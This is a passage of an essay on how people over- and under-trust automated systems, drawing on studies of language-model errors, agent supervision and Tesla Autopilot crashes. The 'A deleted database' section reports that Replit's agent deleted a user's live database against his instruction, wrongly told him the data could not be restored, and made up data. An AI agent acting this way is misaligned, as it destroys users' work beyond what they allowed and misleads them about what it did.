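GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the two lower thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which does the most harm where mistakes are serious. In their examples, Llama-2 answered one question correctly, which raised people's expectations for another, but it got that one wrong. In one example, the model kept track of players swapping positions in a football team but failed on an almost identical problem.

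The safer conclusion from the high-stakes result is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. The figures imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. That difference may be noise, since each figure rests on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, another gets 60 wrong, and people are equally likely to believe any wrong answer. The second model does three times as much damage but gets the same score at high stakes.

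All eight models are from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. People may still fail to predict the errors newer models make, even though these models get more of the questions right and people have had more practice with them.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people mind uneven skill. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use it. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a person would not make them. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors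 on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care less about whether a machine's errors resemble human ones than about how clearly they can see the pattern. Nobody misjudges a calculator, even though it is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. In the experiment, both error patterns were about equally easy to notice because the errors depended on a single visible feature of the diagram. General-purpose models rarely fail in such simple patterns, so the result provides little evidence about gaps in ability that users can't see.

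### From short tasks to long ones

Users can also overtrust AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, by assuming that success on short tasks predicts success on long ones. A programmer whose agent has handled a series of ten-minute jobs may give it a job that would take her all day. The research organisation METR measures how success depends on task length. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours.

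Success on short tasks can mislead users about long ones. Suppose, as a simple model, that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. With a horizon of five hours, its chance of completing a task that takes a person m minutes is 0.5 raised to the power m/300. It completes 98% of ten-minute tasks, 87% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks. A user has a 63% chance of seeing 20 ten-minute tasks in a row succeed. If she then expects a 98% success rate on five-hour tasks, she overestimates it by 48 percentage points, and she has seen no failure that would reveal the error.

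On the same assumption, the 80% horizon would be about 97 minutes, and a user who needs 99% reliability could rely on the model only for tasks of up to about four minutes. Tasks of the same length surely vary in risk, which makes the 80% horizon even shorter. Newer models have longer horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the same assumption would give an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

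These figures come from tests in which nobody could help the model and its mistakes had no real consequences. Results may be better when a user steps in at the right moment and worse when the instructions are vague. The arithmetic also doesn't show that people expect long tasks to go as well as short ones. They may well be more careful with a day's work than with ten minutes' worth, but experiments are needed to find out whether they are careful enough.

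### When the model changes

A system's track record also becomes a less reliable guide when a company replaces the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her belief about when to trust the program is now wrong, even though the program is more accurate overall.

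They tested the idea in an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could also work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would also earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, and their earnings improved. For others, it also introduced new errors, and they earned less than workers who had received no update.

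Because of the payoffs, a better adviser can leave people poorer. Someone who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts its advice on 80 of 100 objects and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall among those 80. If she still accepts the advice on the same 80 objects, she earns $2.60 from the 65 correct answers and loses $2.40 on the 15 errors, leaving her with 20 cents.

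Ordinary training does not prevent an updated program from failing on cases the earlier version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple program on 200 hospital records to predict which patients would die, then trained its successor on 5,000. The successor was better at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive, but it got right only 40% of the cases the first program had got right. They also showed that developers can penalise new errors during training, up to a point, without losing much accuracy.

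The workers in the game could recover from a bad update because they saw the result of every decision. Users of language models often get no such feedback, so they could hold outdated beliefs about what a model can do for much longer. No comparable experiment with updates to language models seems to exist, but there are reasons to expect the problem. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that the later stages of training change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so two versions of one base model can behave differently. Companies can also change the instructions, tools and filters around a model. Users notice some changes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, includes a category for unexpected downgrades and version changes. But users are more likely to notice a duller style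 than a new kind of error in answers they can't check.

### How people supervise agents

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that runs commands and changes files on a programmer's computer. In late 2025 and early 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

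Trust that grew with each success could explain that, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) If experienced users had just stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised, letting the agent run and stepping in when something went wrong.

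The interruptions count against the simplest form of overtrust, but they are only partial evidence of good supervision. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help. Users who approve actions automatically also have to interrupt the agent to redirect it, whereas a newer user could refuse its next request. People can interrupt only when they notice something, so a programmer who often corrects her agent's approach may still believe, mistakenly, that it would never delete the wrong database.

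Experienced users may also have had good reason to give the agent more freedom. Between August and December 2025, the agent doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the staff intervened less (3.3 times a session, down from 5.4). Anthropic argues that agents could handle more freedom than people give them. It notes that only about one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than 42 minutes, while METR estimates that Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures the agent's running time and the other a person's working time. A 50% chance of success would also be too low for many users. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in concluding that agents can handle more freedom.

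Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones, where step-by-step approval is less practical. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, which helps if it stops at the right moments. However, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success.

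Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested supervision directly. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an artificial environment. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

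In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests. This is weak evidence of overtrust, because most of the commands are probably safe and approving them is correct. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't defer to it on everything. Plans may be easier to judge than lines of code, or people may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them.

The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret for the same reason as the crashes at Volvo. After 50 harmless requests, a tester may have believed that the agent never issues dangerous commands, or she may have known that it could and stopped reading anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the second possibility "approval fatigue". Some of the fall may also come from comparing different people, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

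The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers with real files. The study also supported a commercial decision. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these requests by default on several plans with an automatic check, which had blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people protecting their own files rejected such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

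### Knowing how the model works

A user who understands how a system works should be better at predicting where it fails. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Each wrote a job application letter with an assistant that suggested the next words or sentences. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Before writing, half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated suggestions.

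The researchers expected the second group to catch more mistakes. These participants understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they left more errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues think this understanding may have made them overconfident. The longer video mostly explained why the assistant works rather than where its suggestions go wrong. It described how a language model continues the text already on the page and how a filter then trims the list of suggestions.

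The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, which could account for some of the missed errors. An eight-person pilot study had the opposite result, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted after the longer video and 22% of those accepted after the shorter one. Anyone who reads carefully can also see a grammar mistake, so the experiment tested how well people check suggestions more than whether they can foresee a hidden failure.

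### When people expect too little

Bids in the diagram experiment suggest that people also refuse help that would have benefited them. Participants won 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram, and the auction rules made it best to bid what they thought that chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time should therefore have bid 45 cents.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | 1 | 3 | 5 |
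|---|---|---|---|
| Bid that would match the success rate seen | 45 cents | 35 cents | 25 cents |
| Average bid | 27 cents | 24 cents | 21 cents |

People who had seen a tool succeed nine times in ten bid as if it would succeed only 54% of the time. They may have disliked the gamble or doubted that they could write a good description, which they now had to do themselves, so the low bids don't measure only distrust of the tool. But these reasons don't easily explain why people bid so little more for the best tool than for the worst. Bids that matched the tools' records would have differed by 20 cents, but the actual bids differed by six cents.

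Other studies found that people overreact to errors. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, report that people judge an AI by what humans find difficult, so a failure on an easy task lowers their opinion of it too far and they use it too little. Research from 2015, cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people avoided a forecasting program after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Some people also start with a low opinion of AI. Lin argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" lead them to dismiss abilities that models have. However, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

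Too little trust leads to a loss that can be calculated in the same way as the loss from too much. If a person refuses to rely on a system whose actual success rate c(s) is above her threshold t, she gives up (c(s) − t) × (L + G) on average. For a routine summary that she can easily redo, with G = 1 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and she gives up an average of 0.9 each time she refuses a model that succeeds 95% of the time. She will rarely discover this loss, because she doesn't see the summaries the model would have written.

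Whether people trust a model too much or too little probably depends on which of its mistakes they can see, so one person can do both with the same model. For example, someone who once saw a model miscount the letters in a word may stop using it for long summaries, which it does well, but still accept its incorrect reading of a contract because she cannot recognize the error.

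## What a critical failure reveals

Someone who sees a language model miscount the letters in a word learns something about its limits, and the mistake does almost no harm. In a critical situation, a person learns about a system's limits from a failure that causes damage. Such situations are rare. The person is wrong about what the system can do, the stakes are high, and she has little time to step in.

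A user's wrong belief about a system can stay hidden until a critical failure when the situation is rare, the stakes are high and she has little time to react. Each of these conditions removes an easier way of discovering the mistake. If the situation were common, she would have met it in her first weeks with the system. If the stakes were low, she could let the system fail and remember the result. If she had minutes instead of seconds, she could watch it go wrong and take over. Her time to react starts only when she can first notice a problem, which may be long after the system has failed. The crew of the Royal Majesty had many hours to correct the ship's course, but they did not know it was wrong.

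### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway drove at 74 mph into the side of a lorry that was turning left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates such accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the trip from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

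Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, never detected the lorry. The car did not slow down, sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot had detected a vehicle ahead seven times earlier in the trip. The driver had therefore seen it handle traffic in front of him, but this was no evidence of how it would handle a trailer sideways across the road.

According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel, on roads that cars enter and leave by ramps. Lorries don't turn left across traffic on such roads, so a driver who followed the manual could have used the system for a long time without meeting the situation that killed this driver. But the car let him switch the system on elsewhere, and on this highway it would have accepted speeds of up to 90 mph. He could easily have taken that as a sign that the road was suitable.

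There is little evidence of what the driver believed. During 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car sensed his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It displayed a reminder seven times and followed six of these with a chime, and each time he responded before the louder chime that would have come next. His last action was to set the speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds, or about 3.7 km, before the crash. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, but his phone and one laptop were too damaged to rule it out.

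The NTSB listed the probable causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that the car's design contributed by letting him disengage for so long. The data support the finding of overreliance, since he left the driving to a system that could not do all of it. But they do not show whether he thought it would stop for a crossing lorry, or whether he had thought about crossing lorries at all.

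### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang's Tesla Model X was on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on, when it steered into the wedge of road between the lane and an exit ramp and hit the barrier at about 70 mph. The crash killed Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer who had seen the car make the same error before. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

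Huang had reported that Autopilot steered towards this area on earlier trips, and the car's data showed that he had corrected the steering, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020) reports that this happened once four days before the crash and once several weeks before. In the last six seconds of the fatal trip, the car did not detect his hands on the wheel, and he did not brake. The NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to Huang's failure to respond. It concluded that he did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot.

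This is better evidence of belief than investigators had at Williston, because it dates from before the crash. It also counts against a simple false belief, since Huang knew that the car could fail at this spot. He may have underestimated how often it did. Or he may have judged the car correctly but overestimated his own vigilance, because he had caught the error every time so far. A run of successful corrections can mislead a driver about his vigilance, just as a run of good drives can mislead him about the car.

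### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee survived his crash and could testify about what he had expected. On 25 April 2019, he was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

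At the trial in Miami in July 2025, McGee said "I trusted the technology too much". AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question* reports that he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it. In transcript passages quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), he said he became too comfortable as he "continued to have good, successful drives". This is close to the model of Ullrich and colleagues, in which each success adds some trust.

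The driver had given police a shorter account at the scene, quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). He said he had dropped his phone, looked down and run the stop sign, and he did not mention expecting the car to stop. Both accounts can be true, because a driver who expects his car to brake has less reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor. But he gave the fuller account years later, when lawyers were arguing about this point, and it let him share the blame with Tesla. Tesla's explanation matched the shorter account. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's statement that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that it had nothing to do with Autopilot.

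Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee also received 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, including one on the fatal drive. The car issued a strikeout after a driver ignored several alerts, and switched Autopilot off until he put the car into park and back into drive. These were warnings that he was not supervising properly, not that the car might fail to stop for a parked vehicle, so he could receive all 23 and still trust it to brake for one.

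Judge Beth Bloom wrote in a pretrial ruling that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also allowed the failure-to-warn claim against Tesla to proceed, partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures and adds that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

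In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and the appeal continues. In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The two sides still disagree about whether a wrong belief or carelessness explains the crash. The verdict can't settle that, because the jury had to divide responsibility but did not have to decide how likely McGee thought the car was to brake.

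### A deleted database

Users of AI agents can lose data in a similar way. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. According to the agent's messages, he could not restore the data, but he then did so. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

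Lemkin appears to have assumed that telling the agent not to do something made it impossible, but an instruction to a language model only makes an action less likely. A user can't see the difference as long as the agent follows the instruction. His posts are fairly good evidence of what he believed because he wrote many of them before the deletion. He had already complained that the agent was making up data, so he had seen it fail, but in a different way. Experts can be surprised too, as AI developers were in 2026 by what their own agents did during tests.

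### What one failure can prove

A single failure can be much stronger evidence about a system than hundreds of successes. After 500 good uses, the buyer in the earlier example thought it 56% likely that her system was the broad kind. If it fails on the next use, that probability falls to about 1.4%, because the narrow system fails 90 times as often as the broad one (in 0.045% of uses compared with 0.0005%).

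This assumes that a system can fail only because of the limit she is worried about. Suppose both kinds also have a random fault once in 10,000 uses. The narrow system then fails only about five times as often as the broad one, and after one failure she should still think there is a 19% chance that hers is broad. How much she learns therefore depends on whether she can tell a random fault from a limit of the design.

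One way to tell whether a failure was random is to look for others in similar circumstances. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, almost three years after Williston. Another Tesla with Autopilot on struck a semitrailer, and the Tesla's driver died. A random fault could explain either crash alone, but it is a poor explanation for two such similar ones. The resemblance suggests that the system fails in a kind of situation that a driver could have recognised beforehand, as the exact definition of overtrust requires.

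A failure proves less about the person. Either a false belief or lapsed attention could have caused the Williston and Key Largo crashes, and the Volvo experiments showed that the two are hard to tell apart even with cameras in the car. It may also be that nobody could have prevented the failure in the time available.

### When nobody could have reacted in time

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested 32 people in a German driving simulator on a failure they had first observed in real cars (*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*). Partial automation can fail to hold its lane in tight bends because UN rules limit the sideways acceleration it can apply to 3 metres per second squared. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. The simulated bend had a radius of 190 metres, so the system could hold its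 lane only up to about 86 km/h. After nearly 9 km of faultless driving, the car entered the bend faster than that and drifted into the path of an oncoming car.

According to the study's summary, none of the 32 participants could avoid leaving their lane. But in the full text, one participant, who had little confidence in such systems, is reported to have kept overriding the automation and driven the bend by hand. The other 31 had the system on, and all crossed the centre line.

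They reacted quickly, first moving a hand an average of 0.37 seconds after the car began to cross the line, at about the moment the warning appeared. Of the 31, 29 had their hands off the wheel and needed another 0.44 seconds to begin steering. They spent 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane, where the other car would have reached them after about 2.75 seconds. Half of the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet on the system's limits, but they did no better than the rest.

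The result was almost inevitable, because there was no sign of trouble until the car reached the line. To stay in the lane, a driver had to take over while everything still looked normal. Faster reflexes would have shortened the time in the wrong lane but not prevented the error. The one participant who stayed safe did so by not relying on the system, which also meant giving up any benefit it offered on the rest of the road.

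The same people also experienced an emergency stop for no reason, with a lorry behind them. Half experienced it before the bend and half after. They could cancel the stop only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 did not press it. Of those 25, seven braked, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did nothing. Drivers have years of practice at braking in an emergency and almost none at accelerating, so their failure to cancel the stop is weak evidence of how much they trusted the car.

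People who hear about such crashes tend to blame the driver anyway. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five short stories about a car that drove itself well for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to take over and crashed. Depending on the story, he had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

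On a 100-point scale, participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and they understood that lower awareness made it harder for him to take over. But this didn't measurably change how much they blamed him. They assigned the driver 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer, and they blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

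The stories did not state that the crash was unavoidable, so some participants may have thought that a better driver would have avoided it. Beckers and colleagues also asked about responsibility in a broad sense that includes legal duty, and a person can believe that the driver had a duty to supervise while admitting that few people could fulfil it. Still, the jurors in Miami, who heard weeks of evidence instead of reading a few sentences, assigned only a third of the responsibility to Tesla.

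### Hindsight and circular labels

Until the Williston crash at 4:36 p.m., the driver's trip looked like many that end safely. If the lorry driver had waited, nobody would have examined how long he touched the steering wheel. Anyone who knows how the trip ended is likely to think the danger was more obvious than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. The objection to accident reports is that they may describe as overtrust what everyone would have considered normal use an hour earlier.

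The definition used here avoids this in principle because it does not mention the outcome. A driver who overtrusts his car does so on every trip, including those on which no lorry appears. In practice, investigators still have to establish his believed success b(s) and the car's actual success c(s). Engineers can measure c(s) by testing the car after a crash, but no one can measure b(s) if the driver died, and a survivor may remember it differently once he knows what happened.

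Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that labels such as complacency only rename the outcome. If a driver fails to notice a lorry, we say he was complacent, but our only evidence of complacency is that he failed to notice it. An explanation of this kind can never be wrong, so it doesn't tell us why he failed to notice the lorry.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that researchers can measure trust and similar states separately from the performance those states are supposed to explain, and that predictions based on them can fail. For example, if both groups in the experiment with the four gauges had done equally well, the result would have contradicted the prediction that people would monitor a steady program worse than a varying one.

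The reply is convincing for experiments but less so for accident reports, because the investigator starts from the crash. The NTSB's finding at Williston is only partly circular. The 25 seconds of contact with the wheel were recorded in the half-hour before the collision, so they are independent evidence that the driver relied heavily on the car. But the NTSB also concluded that this reliance made him inattentive and that he did not react because he was inattentive. Those conclusions are plausible, but no independent measurement supports them.

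### Whether people learn from a failure

The best-known evidence that they may not is the 2016 experiment, mentioned earlier, in which a robot led people through a smoke-filled building. Robinette and colleagues had the robot guide each participant to a meeting room to fill in a survey, and for some it took obvious wrong turns on the way. While the participants wrote, smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. When they came out, the robot directed them away from the door they had entered through and contrary to the emergency exit sign.

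All 26 people in the main part of the experiment followed the robot, even though it had just guided half of them badly. Across all versions of the experiment, 95% of participants followed the robot or stayed beside it. Some did so even after a staff member had apologised and told them the robot was broken. Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people the wrong way.

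Participants who saw the robot make wrong turns may have trusted it less and still followed it. Suppose the wrong turns lower a woman's estimate that the robot knows the way out from 0.9 to 0.6. If she gives herself only a 0.5 chance of finding an exit in the smoke, she will still follow it. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so a drop of this size would not have been visible in their behavior. However, few participants should have rated their own chances that low, because they knew the way they had just come in.

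The participants may also have doubted the alarm. A volunteer in a university study who sees smoke a few minutes after meeting an experimental robot could suspect that the two are connected and take the robot's directions as the next part of the study. Those who stayed beside the robot may have been waiting for someone to tell them what to do. A robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still have a reliable map of the exits, if its designers had built it for emergencies.

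*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a figure for the system's confidence. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

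For one group, the system's confidence figures were a good guide throughout. For a second group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but shown with high confidence, and the last 45 were as dependable as in the first group. Bets averaged 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. After the five errors, the second group was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% correct, compared with 89%), and its winnings grew by 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2, a difference of about 54 cents over the last 45 questions. People reduced their bets much less when the system was right but showed low confidence.

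Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bet after question 40 (cents) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Winnings from question 19 on (cents) | 207 | 188 | 193 | 158 | 147 | 118 |

Losing trust in the system did not give people a better picture of it. The drop in bets after a single error could be due to chance. Bets fell further after three and five errors and then levelled off, but winnings kept falling. People who had seen nine errors bet more than those who had seen five but won less, because for a while they were much worse at judging which answers to believe.

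The two studies differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical. In the betting game, people saw every error, could make a smaller bet as a safe alternative, and could take their time. In the building study, participants had seen the robot fail at one task and then had to decide under pressure whether to trust it with another. A critical situation is more like the building study, while a survivor's later decision about whether to use the system again is more like the betting game.

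That decision can lead to the opposite mistake. A user who reasoned "it is good at A, so it must be good at B" may conclude after a failure at B that the system is bad at everything. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and having the system make the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the unaffected type. People distinguished between the two, but more than half of the loss of trust carried over. In the feeding robot experiment, average trust even ended lower than it had been before the trip.

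Some carry-over makes sense, because a program that is confidently wrong about mathematics may have a faulty way of estimating confidence, which would also affect its trivia answers. In the game, the trivia answers were unaffected, so the extra caution only cost money. Outside a laboratory, the right response is to lower b(s) in every situation that shares the cause of the failure and nowhere else, but a user who has seen one failure seldom knows its cause.

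If she can't find out, distrusting the whole system may be the better mistake. The earlier driver's car always failed in ten situations out of 10,000. If each failure lost her 9,999, she would be better off giving up the system, even though the car would have handled all the other situations, but if each lost her only 99, giving it up would be a waste.

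## How to find the mismatch before a failure does

A driver who stops using her car's automation after one failure, because she can't tell where else it would fail, also loses its help in the situations it handles well. If someone had compared her expectations with the car's abilities beforehand, one situation at a time, she might have avoided the failure and kept using the automation.

### Measuring beliefs by situation

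Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a general statement, such as "I trust the steering assistance". Their answers do not show where a belief is wrong. The invented figures below are for a driver who should rely on her car only when it succeeds more than 99 times in 100.

| Situation (invented figures) | Believed success b(s) | Actual success c(s) | What she does | What she should do |
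|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car ahead | 0.999 | 0.9995 | Relies on the car | Rely on the car |
| Cyclist at the edge of the lane | 0.95 | 0.90 | Brakes herself | Brake herself |
| Car ahead brakes in heavy rain | 0.97 | 0.995 | Brakes herself | Rely on the car |
| Stationary lorry in the lane | 0.995 | 0.10 | Relies on the car | Brake herself |

The driver overtrusts the car only when a stationary lorry blocks the lane. She also overestimates how well it handles cyclists, but this does no harm because she brakes for them anyway. In heavy rain, she trusts it too little. A second driver might know that the car can't be relied on to handle stationary lorries but otherwise hold the same beliefs. Both could rate their trust in the car at 6 out of 7, because lorries so rarely block the lane.

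General ratings may also miss a change that shows in behaviour. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, had 96 people drive a car with partial automation and face a staged emergency on a test track. Afterwards, the odds of a driver keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by half. The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road while a video was playing also fell, by 8 percentage points. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, possibly because the published ratings were about the steering, while half of the participants had faced an emergency that tested the speed control.

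A few tests can confirm a large error like the one about the lorry. A car that stops for a stationary lorry one time in ten has only a 0.1% chance of passing three tests in a row, so three runs at a foam dummy would almost certainly expose the error. Confirming that a car stops more than 99% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, by the rule of three.

Measuring the driver's belief is harder, since few people can say whether they mean 0.99 or 0.999. Researchers can ask how many lorries out of 1,000 the car would stop for, or let people bet on the next test, as Dhuliawala and colleagues did with answers from an AI system. The questions also have to describe the situation precisely, because "a stopped car" could mean one that is already standing still or one that the driver's car follows as it comes to a stop. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead,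 and Russell and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Itoh in which some drivers expected it to brake for a vehicle that was already standing still. Itoh suggested that they expected this because they had often seen it brake behind vehicles that were coming to a stop.

The method's main weakness is that it finds errors only in situations somebody thought to ask about. For a car, engineers can draw up a fairly good list of situations to ask about from the sensor design and past crashes. The survey behind the human generalization function asked people for similar predictions about language models, but nobody could list everything users might ask a model to do.

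### Telling people the limits

A manufacturer that knows drivers are wrong about lorries can tell them, but this doesn't always prevent crashes. The class at Volvo took this approach, and 16 of its 60 drivers still crashed. The experiment by Russell and colleagues helps explain what a description can and can't change.

Researchers modified the steering of an Infiniti so that it either handled most bends or wandered between the lane markings and could not manage bends alone. A training presentation and a talk in the car described the steering to drivers as either strong or weak. Drivers in the "strong" group were told that they "may need to intervene in rare circumstances", and the others that they would probably need to intervene. For each version of the steering, half of the drivers heard the matching description and half heard the wrong one.

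On public roads, drivers who had heard that the steering was strong had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, while the steering's actual quality made no measurable difference. But in the feeding robot experiment, experience soon outweighed the video in people's trust ratings. The drivers had only about 45 minutes on the road, so they may not have had time to revise their expectations.

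The evidence for this effect is thin. The odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 (no effect) to 9.3. Drivers kept their hands on the wheel throughout in 66 of the short samples from people who had heard the weak description and in 63 from the others, so the two groups were about equally likely to be fully careful.

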